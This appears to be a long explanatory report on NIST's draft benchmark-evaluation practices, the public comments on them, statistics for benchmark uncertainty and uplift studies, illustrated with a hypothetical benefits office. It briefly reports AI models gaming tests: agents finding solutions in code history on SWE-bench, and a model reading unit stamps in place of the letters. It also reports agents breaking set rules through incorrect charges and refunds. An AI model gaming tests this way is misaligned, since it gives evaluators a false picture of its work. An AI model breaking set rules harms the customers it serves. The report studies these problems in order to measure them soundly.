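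NIST calls elicitation "performance optimization", and it can inflate test scores. The office will want to improve its prompt by trying a version, checking the score and trying again. After twenty rounds on the same 200 letters, the prompt suits those letters in particular, and the score overstates how well it will work on next month's mail. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets of test items: two to five items for early experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand.

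With 200 letters, those percentages would leave only 40 to 60 for the final score. The guide calls them a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. The simplest solution is to have the clerks sort another 150 letters for tuning and keep the original 200 for the final score. That would take a few days of the clerks' time, which is probably the largest expense in the test.

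Before the full run, the office tests the software on ten of the tuning letters. It records the model version, the company hosting the model, the prompt and every setting. The host matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts, for instance if one compresses it to save money.

Practice 2.4, debugging, mostly comes down to reading what the model wrote. Three problems are easy to imagine here:

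- The model writes "This is a complaint" where the scoring software accepts only "complaint".
- It refuses to handle a letter that contains a threat, which is a letter the office must not lose.
- The old letters still carry the stamp of the unit that dealt with them. The model reads "Complaints Unit" and gets the answer right without reading the letter.

The stamp is the most dangerous of the three because it raises the score, and people rarely investigate good results. Here the office finds the stamps during the small run, removes them from all the scans and starts again.

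### Analysis and the report

The model matches the clerks on 184 of the 200 letters, or 92 percent. Practice 3.1 covers how much that score could be due to chance. NIST identifies two sources of variation. A model may answer the same question differently the next time, and the questions are only a sample of those the test could have included. For the office, the second source alone gives a range of about 88 to 96 percent. NIST covers the statistics in a separate publication, AI 800-3. The Princeton comment quotes the draft's warning that such calculations may leave out the wording of the prompt, which can also change the score.

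Under Practice 3.2, evaluators share the details of the test and consider publishing results for each item as well as the average. NIST treats the release of transcripts, the full record of what the model read and wrote, as another emerging practice. SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, is a good precedent because its maintainers publish logs of each entry. NIST recounts in its advice on cheating that when somebody discovered models could find solutions in the history of the code they were working on, outsiders could use the logs to assess how much this had affected the rankings.

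The benefits office can't do the same, because its transcripts contain claimants' names and medical details. It can publish the prompt, settings, code and a table showing the category that the clerks and the model each gave every letter, but not the letter's text. A few invented letters would show readers what the task looks like. An outsider could then check the arithmetic but not the clerks' judgment, so the office should let an auditor see the originals.

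Practice 3.3 asks for qualified claims. The office's published summary might read:

> We tested one model on 200 letters received in the past three months. It chose the same category as our clerks for 184 of them (92 percent; the likely range is 88 to 96). It misplaced 5 of the 40 urgent claims. Two clerks working separately agreed on 94 percent of the letters. All the letters were in English. We did not test whether the model understands benefits rules. For now it will suggest a category, and a clerk will confirm it.

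A supplier would rather report that the model is "92 percent accurate". That is true, but it leaves out that the model misplaced one in eight urgent claims, and the office based its decision on that error rate.

### How far the draft answers the Action Plan

An agency with a competent technical team could run a much sounder test by following the draft than it would otherwise. In that sense, NIST has delivered a draft of the agency guidelines the White House requested. NIST (2026) included that request in slides on its AI work that March. But its announcement of AI 800-2 mentions neither federal agencies nor the Action Plan, and the draft is intended for evaluators in general.

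NIST's draft gives agencies a method for testing how well a system serves their mission and leaves them to decide what matters. In the letter-sorting test, however, the hardest decisions all came in the first stage, before anyone wrote code. An agency needs people who know the work at that stage as much as it needs engineers. The draft offers less help with testing for compliance with existing law, the other purpose the White House named, and this was the main complaint of a coalition of civil rights groups.

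CAISI accepted comments until 31 March 2026 and said it did not plan to publish them, so the only public comments are those that senders posted themselves. No AI developer or commercial testing company appears to have posted one.

### The case for measuring reliability

The Princeton researchers welcomed the draft's structure but argued that benchmark tests measure little beyond how often a system succeeds. Their evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which draws on aviation, nuclear power and car safety to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

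| Dimension | Question | What the measures compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Results, steps taken and resources used across identical runs |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy with and without technical faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Its stated confidence and its actual results |
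| Safety | How bad are its failures? | How often it breaks set rules, and how severe the breaches are |

To measure consistency, evaluators run each task several times. If *p* is the share of successful runs, the task's consistency is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy. An agent that fails every run can therefore get a perfect score, so the score means little without the success rate.

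In the benefits office, suppose that two models both sort 92 percent of letters correctly, so a single run of the benchmark gives them the same score. The first always fails on the same 16 letters, which are the handwritten ones. Its consistency is 1, and the office can send handwritten mail to a clerk. The second has an 8 percent chance of failing on any letter. Over many runs its consistency would be about 0.71, and in five runs it would misplace about a third of the letters at least once. No rule about which letters to hold back would help, because the model is equally likely to fail on any of them.

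Robustness is the score under changed conditions divided by the original score, capped at 1. If rewording the prompt reduced the office's score from 92 to 81 percent, the model's robustness to rewording would be 0.88. The main measure of predictability is one minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). An agent that is 90 percent sure loses 0.81 on a task if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

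Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on jobs such as web research, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each instruction, changed the format of its data, and made its tools fail with 20 percent probability. Afterwards they asked it how confident it was.

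Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even as accuracy rose. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely noticeable on GAIA. All the models were inconsistent, and small ones were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many had trouble with rephrased requests, which are more common in an office. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rates more closely. In customer service, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

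The Princeton comment drew on an earlier stage of this work, which covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. In March, the comment said that most agents could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. In the later results, recent models have generally improved at this in customer service but not on GAIA. The researchers credit outside readers with finding an error in how an earlier version of the paper stated the consistency calculation.

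The Princeton team also found that errors in an answer key can lower an agent's predictability score. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When the Princeton team dropped those tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. The benefits office would have the same problem if its clerks had missorted a few of the 200 letters.

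Two benchmarks are limited evidence for a claim about AI agents in general, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They used one software setup per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety, and different measures would have given different scores. But the case for repeated runs depends only on the fact that models sometimes answer the same question differently, not on the two-year trend.

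The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a standard objective and repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft already lists the number of trials per item as a setting, but they say it presents the choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. NIST favors automated benchmarks because many organizations have little time or money, and that concern carries some weight here. Five runs of a long agent task, plus reworded and faulty versions, can multiply the cost many times over. The objection is weak for letter-sorting, where five runs of 200 letters are only 1,000 short requests to a model. As a compromise, Rabanser and colleagues sensibly suggest demanding more reliability where an agent acts without a person checking its work. The draft could adopt that without imposing all twelve measures on everyone.

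### Discrimination and the people affected

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance (NFHA) had examined the draft by applying it to a real problem. It tested several language models that recommended homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and for "steering", which means directing people toward or away from neighborhoods because of their race. NFHA concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first stage, because even a flawless test will miss discrimination if nobody decides to look for it.

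The groups asked NIST to add two checks to Practice 1.1 for systems in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending, health care and employment. The first is for disparate treatment: does the model respond differently to the same input when only the person's race, sex or other protected characteristic changes? The second is for disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group even though the model treats every input alike. They also wanted:

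- results broken down by protected group;
- a role for legal and compliance teams in designing the test;
- several methods of testing, including human review;
- monitoring after release;
- advice on what to do if a test finds harm.

NFHA asked for human review because of its experience with its own housing test. It had scored the test automatically, but only a manual check of the raw data revealed made-up content and faulty prompts. NFHA also found that the supplier of the scoring model could withdraw it, which would break the whole test.

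Both discrimination checks would be easy to add to the letter-sorting test. For disparate treatment, the office could submit each letter twice under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds and count how often the category changes. For disparate impact, it could compare error rates for letters from native English speakers with those for letters from people still learning English. The groups say benefits agencies are among the public bodies that already use AI, often without proper evaluation.

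NIST's reasons for the draft's narrow scope answer only part of this letter. They explain why the draft omits human review and monitoring after release, since these are different types of test and NIST had said that guidelines for other types would follow. Discrimination checks of the kind described here are automated benchmark tests, so the format doesn't explain their absence. The draft's focus on capabilities explains it better, but not fully, because NIST acknowledges in the draft that its practices also apply to other behavior.

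Politics may matter more. The same NIST slides list the Action Plan's request to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. Under that instruction, NIST is unlikely to add a chapter on disparate impact on its own initiative. But the plan also calls for guidance on complying with existing law, which forbids discrimination in housing, lending and employment. NIST could include a test for disparate treatment for that reason alone.

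In places, the groups asked NIST to "require" certain steps, which a voluntary guideline can't do. They also said that AI benchmarks should reflect the "lived realities" of the communities AI systems affect, yet they named only legal and compliance staff for the design work. In the benefits office, a claimant who had waited two months for an answer might be the best person to say what counts as urgent.

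### A third comment, and the draft's status

The Box Commons is a little-known group that promotes credentials for AI agents, so it has a stake in how people use test results. Its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praised the draft's treatment of agents, including limits on their time and spending, and noted that the draft doesn't cover when to repeat a test. The benefits office could address this by rerunning its 200 letters whenever the supplier changes the model. That would still be an automated benchmark, so NIST's reasons for the draft's scope don't rule it out.

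The group also wanted advice for results that feed into certification, where pass marks and the evaluator's independence matter more. It also wanted reports that insurers and other non-technical readers can understand. NIST had named technical staff as its main audience, which explains the omission, but it had also invited comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers. A one-paragraph summary like the benefits office's would help those readers and take almost no extra work.

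As of early December 2026, eight months after the comment period closed, NIST appears not to have published a final or renumbered version of NIST AI 800-2. The International Network still linked to the initial draft in July. NIST has since changed how it numbers at least some of these documents. Its 24 November draft on measuring uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801, so a final version of the benchmark practices may also appear under a different number.

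The draft has had some influence abroad. In February, NIST (2026) said that an early consensus among the International Network's members reflected CAISI efforts such as this draft, and the Network's July guide refers readers to it throughout. This is better evidence of use than exists for most drafts. But the guide is for outside evaluators, and it isn't evidence that any federal agency has used the practices to test its own systems.

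## How to calculate the uncertainty in a benchmark score

The benefits office got its likely range of 88 to 96 percent by asking the model about each letter only once. Evaluators often ask each question several times, which makes it easier to miscalculate the margin of error.

In February 2026, less than three weeks after the draft benchmark practices came out, NIST published a final report on this problem, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It fits the Action Plan's second action (the science of measurement) better than the first, because it develops a method and lets agencies decide whether to use it.

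### Two kinds of accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that evaluators tend to report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

Suppose the benefits office is considering a second model, which would answer staff questions about benefits rules, and caseworkers write 200 test questions. If the supplier later updates the model, the office can compare the two versions' benchmark accuracy to see whether the new one does better on the same 200 questions. But most buyers want to know how often a model will be right about new questions, such as the ones staff will ask next month, and for that they need generalized accuracy.

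Benchmark accuracy is still the natural choice in some research. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, checked its margins of error against it in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). The paper kept the problems fixed, simulated 1,000 new runs with four answers per problem, and counted how often each interval contained the true average for those problems.

### The calculation, step by step

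The model answers each of the 200 questions five times and gets 700 of the 1,000 answers right, or 70 percent. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of a single answer (its average squared distance from the mean) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

That variance has two parts. Some questions are harder than others, and the model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. To measure the second part, the office calculates the variance of the answers to each question. A question with five right answers out of five has a variance of 0. A question with three out of five gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which the office multiplies by 5/4 because a sample of five answers slightly understates the variance. If the average over all 200 questions is 0.09, the remaining 0.12 is the variance between questions.

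The office calculates the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, by dividing a variance by a number of observations and taking the square root. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If the office repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of these intervals should contain the true value. The formulas below follow Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide by an Anthropic researcher.

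| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat all 1,000 answers as independent | √(0.21 / 1,000) = 0.0145 | ±2.8 points |
| Benchmark accuracy (these 200 questions) | √(0.09 / 1,000) = 0.0095 | ±1.9 points |
| Generalized accuracy (all questions of this kind) | √((0.12 + 0.09/5) / 200) = 0.0263 | ±5.1 points |

For benchmark accuracy, the set of questions is fixed, so differences in their difficulty add no uncertainty. The only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question, which the office averages over 1,000 answers. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds uncertainty too, and the office has only 200 of them. Asking each question five times divides the 0.09 variance within questions by five but leaves the 0.12 variance between questions unchanged.

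The first method gives the wrong answer to both questions. It would be correct for 1,000 different questions asked once each. Suppose the office would buy the model only if it was confident that the model's score was at least 66 percent. The model passes with the first method's interval of 67 to 73, but not with the correct interval of 65 to 75.

The formula also helps with planning. One answer per question would have given a margin of ±6.4 points, five give ±5.1, and even an unlimited number would give ±4.8. Doubling the questions to 400, with five answers each, would reduce the margin to ±3.6. After the first few repeats, the office should add new questions instead, although they take caseworkers' time as well as computing.

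To compare two models, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question. Many of the same questions are probably hard for both models, and subtracting cancels that shared difficulty. Suppose a rival model scores 64 percent on the same questions, with about the same standard error. If the office treats the two results as unrelated, the margin on the six-point difference is ±7.3 points, so the lead could be luck. If it subtracts question by question and the question scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to ±5.1 points, which is smaller than the lead. Detecting small differences takes many more questions. In Miller's example, an evaluator needs about 969 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference.

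### The mixed model

NIST's main proposal is to replace these hand calculations with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other fields but not among AI evaluators. In its simplest form, it is

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θⱼ + uᵢ

where

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly;
- the left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, which can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1;
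- θⱼ is the ability of model *j*;
- uᵢ is the random effect of question *i*, which is positive for an easy question and negative for a hard one.

"Random" means the model treats the questions as draws from a larger population. It usually assumes their effects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so σ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty.

An ability of 2 and a σ of 3.4 would reproduce the office's figures. On a typical question, with *u* = 0, the model is right 88 percent of the time. On a question one standard deviation harder, the log-odds are 2 − 3.4 = −1.4 and the model is right 20 percent of the time. On one that is one standard deviation easier, it is right more than 99 percent of the time. The generalized accuracy is the average over the whole bell curve, 70 percent. It is well below 88 percent because an easier question can raise the model's chance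 of being right by at most 12 points, while a harder one can lower it by nearly 88.

Analysts usually fit such a model by maximum likelihood or with a Bayesian method. In maximum likelihood, software searches for the values of θ and σ that make the observed answers most probable. The individual *u* values are unknown, so for each question the software averages over all the values *u* could have, weighted by the bell curve. This average has no exact formula, so the software approximates it. In a Bayesian fit, the analyst first states which values of θ and σ are plausible, and the software updates that range with the data. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of whether AI-written explanations help people make decisions, used maximum likelihood for its main results and a Bayesian fit to check the cases where it found no effect.

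Either way, the estimate for each question also uses the answers to the others. If an AI model answers a question correctly five times out of five, those answers alone give an estimated success rate of 100% on that question. The mixed model pulls that estimate toward those for the other questions, more strongly when the question has few answers.

The fitted model also estimates each question's difficulty, which helps to find faulty questions. If every AI model fails a question that caseworkers consider easy, the answer key may be wrong. The fitted model also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them, as in the worked example, but for many AI models and groups of questions at once.

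### NIST's study of 22 language models

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the answers of 22 frontier models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a test of knowledge in several languages).

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but different margins of error. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, NIST found its intervals much too wide, because it includes uncertainty from sampling questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but imprecise. Asking each question several times narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in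 benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could be sure which model did better on the benchmark's questions without knowing which would do better on similar questions.

The mixed model's advantage was therefore that it estimated generalized accuracy more precisely. Its narrower intervals are useful only if they still contain the true value as often as they should. The simulations support this when the mixed model is well specified, but the real benchmarks can't be used to check it because nobody knows a frontier model's true generalized accuracy.

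Test designers may find NIST's findings about the benchmarks themselves more useful than the narrower intervals. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may be poor even for people. An agency that asks its experts to choose "hard" test cases will probably have the same problem.

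A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one involving questions about small tables of data and the other involving judging whether an argument is logically valid. Splitting the variance showed that the models answered the same question more consistently on the table task, but their scores there varied more from one question to the next. As with the two letter-sorting models, only this pattern lets an office pick out the hard cases for a person in advance. With the pattern on the argument task, the office could ask each question twice and check the cases where the answers disagree.

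### Simpler methods

An agency can avoid the mistake in the worked example without a mixed model by using clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that treats related answers as a group and corrects for how much they agree. Grouping each question's five answers gives the office's ±5.1 points with no assumption about bell curves. Miller used the same correction for questions that belong together, such as several about one passage of text. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on the reading test DROP, but only 10 percent larger on RACE-H, another reading test. The free software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations from a table of test items, using statistical routines that are decades old.

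Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, is closely related to the mixed model. Its basic version gives the probability of a right answer as a function of ability minus difficulty, which is the same equation with the sign of *u* reversed. It works best with data from many AI models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to 192 models and 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, and notes that items nearly all models pass or nearly all fail do little to tell models apart. A testing team could save money by dropping many of these items.

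CAISI already uses the basic version to combine benchmarks into one scale. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted it to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

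Few agencies will have results from 35 models. For a single system, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) recommends a mixture of beta-binomial models, which directly estimates how the chance of success varies from question to question. With five trials per task, the mixture's estimates tracked those from 80 trials. This method seems to suit the benefits office better than item response theory does.

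The error bars in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) don't seem to follow the advice on repeated answers, although CAISI had helped to publish AI 800-3 less than five months earlier. The model scored 95.5 percent on a mathematics benchmark with 55 problems, with a standard error of 1.4 points. A single run of 55 problems can't produce 95.5 percent, but 210 right answers out of 220 can, which would mean four runs. Treating the 220 answers as independent gives the reported standard error of 1.4 points. The other models' results on that benchmark fit the same pattern. This doesn't affect the assessment's conclusions, because the models scored within about two points of each other on that benchmark.

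### When the questions are not a random sample

Estimating generalized accuracy requires assuming that the questions were drawn at random from a larger population, but almost no benchmark is built that way. GPQA-Diamond, for example, contains only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Its generalized accuracy therefore applies to questions that would pass the same filter, which are an unusual subset of science questions.

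A more common problem is that benchmark questions share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each problem template. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when each set had one variant of each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95 percent interval hardly changed in width, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99 percent to 51 percent.

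An approximate textbook correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of questions per source and ρ measures how strongly results from the same source agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely). Suppose the caseworkers' 200 questions include ten on each of 20 sections of the rulebook. With a modest ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.67, and the margin grows from ±5.1 to about ±8.6 points.

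Clustered methods can estimate this extra spread from the test itself, but only if the test has enough sources. With ten templates, resampling whole templates produced intervals that contained the true score 85 percent of the time. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, the equivalent method failed every time, because differences between sources can't be measured from one source. Qiu's solution is to estimate those differences from earlier tests. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the extra spread for a typical new system to within 3 percent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Government testers that keep past results for each question could do this at no extra cost.

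For AI agents, the sample also includes the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used a mixed model with random effects for tasks, models, scaffolds and their combinations on 22 agent benchmarks. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, and 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models alone.

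Adding tasks would have made the rankings only slightly more reliable. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking approaches *M* / (*M* + *S*/*n*), where *M* is the variance in the models' ability, *S* is the variance that arises because different models do better with different scaffolds, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If *M* and *S* are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67 however many tasks there are. Each of the nine benchmarks whose designs Hardy and colleagues report had only two or three scaffolds, and even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. An agency that buys a complete product can ignore most of this, as long as it tests the product with the scaffold its staff will use.

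### When the model is wrong or the test is small

The simplest mixed model assumes that an AI model's chance of success on a question stays the same from run to run, which is often untrue in real data. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* found that results on a mathematics contest and a benchmark for agents varied more between repeated runs than this assumption allows. A model with one added parameter for the extra variation fitted the data much better. The rankings hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

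It also assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the basic item response model, which shares this assumption, with one that lets questions differ in this respect. On English grade-school mathematics, the measure of misfit fell from 0.420 to 0.383. A third version, with one more parameter per question, lowered it only to 0.381. More flexible statistical models tend to fit better even when the simpler model is correct, but the first improvement appeared in every language and the second was negligible, so the assumption probably matters. NIST acknowledges that mixed models assume more than the simpler methods, and notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data.

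The ordinary 95 percent interval is less reliable when a benchmark has few questions. It uses the figure of 1.96, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that, with 100 questions, the intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula also gives a margin of zero if a model gets everything right. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, GPT-5.5 scored "100.0 ± 0.0" on a mathematics benchmark with 30 problems.

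Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly toward 50 percent, or a simple Bayesian calculation. For 30 problems out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89 to 100 percent. The interval matters more for the urgent claims in the benefits office's letter-sorting test. The model misplaced 5 of 40, and the Wilson interval for that error rate runs from about 5 to 26 percent. The office was right to keep a clerk in charge, but the measured error rate of one in eight is only a rough estimate of the risk.

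Clustered standard errors also failed on small tests in these simulations, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every test size. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the ordinary ones.

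Small tests will remain common, since a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for analyzing them. The software fits Bayesian mixed models to nested data and is meant to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, by letting an AI model's results in one area inform the estimates in others. A statistician, or someone with similar skills, has to choose the starting assumptions and check that the fit worked. With so little data, the assumptions can affect the result, so the office should publish them along with the score.

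### Errors that no interval includes

All these methods measure only the uncertainty that comes from sampling questions and answers. If the model saw the 200 questions during training, or the caseworkers' answer key has errors, the score will be wrong but the interval will be no wider. Asking more questions of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the score.

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation shows how large such an error can be. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but closer to a model released eight months earlier on CAISI's set, which included non-public tests. It scored one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and 16 points below it on CAISI's private programming test. Even if DeepSeek had reported a correct margin of error for every score,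 readers would still have misjudged the gap.

The benefits office could make a similar mistake with its 200 questions about the rules. A score of 70 percent, give or take five points, would be a sound estimate of how often the model answers such questions correctly, but the office would need an uplift study to find out whether caseworkers make better decisions with access to the model.

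## Guidance for human studies, custom tests and monitoring after release

A model that answers 70 percent of questions about benefits rules correctly could make caseworkers better at their job if they catch its errors, or worse if they trust it and repeat them. A benchmark can't show which will happen, because no caseworkers take part in it. NIST's draft benchmark practices exclude questions of this kind, but four other NIST projects address them: a draft on uplift studies, a draft framework for custom tests, a report on monitoring, and a planned general standard for AI testing.

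### How an uplift study works

On 24 November 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" is the government's new term for AI). NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so a final version is unlikely before spring.

Researchers outside NIST had already published guides to such studies. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), from researchers at the RAND research institute and several universities, argues for them because most evaluation methods compare AI systems with each other and often fail to measure what a system does for its users, which an uplift study measures directly. An RCT is a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these trials, adapted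 from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether the model helps caseworkers decide claims correctly. The participants should resemble the people who would use the model, so the office recruits a mix of new and experienced caseworkers, not just those who are keen on AI. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to a group that gets the rulebook and the model or to a control group that gets only the rulebook. If caseworkers chose their own group, the more careful ones might all choose the same one, and the office would mistake their care for an effect of the model.

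Every participant has a day to decide the same 20 old claims. Two senior caseworkers have already confirmed the right decision on each. The outcome measure is the percentage of claims each participant decides correctly. The office writes this down before the study because it might otherwise be tempted to report whichever measure looked best. The person who marks the decisions doesn't know which participants had the model.

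The office also has to work out how many people it needs. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. At that level, with the usual 95 percent confidence, the number of people in each group is about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the participants' scores and δ is the smallest difference the study should be able to detect. If σ is 12 points and a gain of less than 6 points wouldn't justify the price of the model, the office needs 15.7 × 144 / 36, or about 63 people per group.

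Many offices can't spare 126 caseworkers, but a pretest can reduce the number needed. Before random assignment, every caseworker decides a separate set of claims without the model, and the analysis adjusts for those scores. If pretest and final scores correlate at 0.7, the office needs only about half as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), or 32 per group. With 20 per group and no pretest, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 11 points or more.

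The office runs the study with 64 people and gets these results:

| Claims | Rulebook only | Rulebook and model | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 on which the model gives correct advice | 77% | 93% | +16 |
| 6 on which it gives wrong advice | 67% | 53% | −14 |
| All 20 | 74% | 81% | +7 |

The margin of error on the last row is about ±4 points. The model almost certainly helps on claims like these, although the true gain could be below the 6 points the office wanted. The second row is more worrying because caseworkers did worse with the model than without it when the model was wrong, so some claimants would lose money they would otherwise have received. Six claims are too few for a precise estimate, but they're enough reason for the office to look for something they have in common.

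The control group in a human study can use an older AI model instead of working without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script, which gives an AI model extra training, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An agency needs this kind of comparison before paying for an upgrade, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI. The pilot also covered only one task, and METR published the result as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

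### Where uplift studies mislead

Kelly and colleagues group their guidelines under five principles. Four are kinds of validity from a 2002 textbook on experiments, and the fifth covers transparency and whether others can repeat and verify the work. The benefits office could make mistakes under each principle.

Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the numbers support the claim. Suppose the office had used 20 people per group with no pretest and found a gain of 3 points. The interval would run from about −4 to +10, and a careless author would report that the model "made no significant difference", when the study was too small to show whether it did. This mistake is much more serious when researchers measure uplift in a dangerous skill, because a reader could take a weak study for proof of safety. The upper end of the interval deserves the most attention in such studies. A study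 can also find effects that don't exist. If the office compared the groups on 20 unrelated measures, it would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the model had no effect.

Internal validity is about whether the model caused the difference between the groups. Some caseworkers in the control group will ask a chatbot on their phones. If a quarter of the control group gets the same help as the other group, a true gain of 8 points will look like 6. Dropouts can bias the result in either direction. For example, if the caseworkers who find the model confusing leave early, the results from those who stay will make it look better than it is.

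The outcome measure can also miss what the office cares about, which is a problem of construct validity. The 20 old claims come with complete files, but in real work a good caseworker notices that a payslip is missing and phones the claimant. Counting claims per hour would be worse, since it rewards careless decisions. NIST lists how to define and measure AI-driven productivity in different fields as an open question in AI measurement.

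The problem is greatest for dangerous skills, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a chemical weapon. Researchers have to study harmless substitutes or test the model alone, as with the DualChem benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem should help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Either way, researchers have to infer the real danger from indirect evidence, and the inference may be weak.

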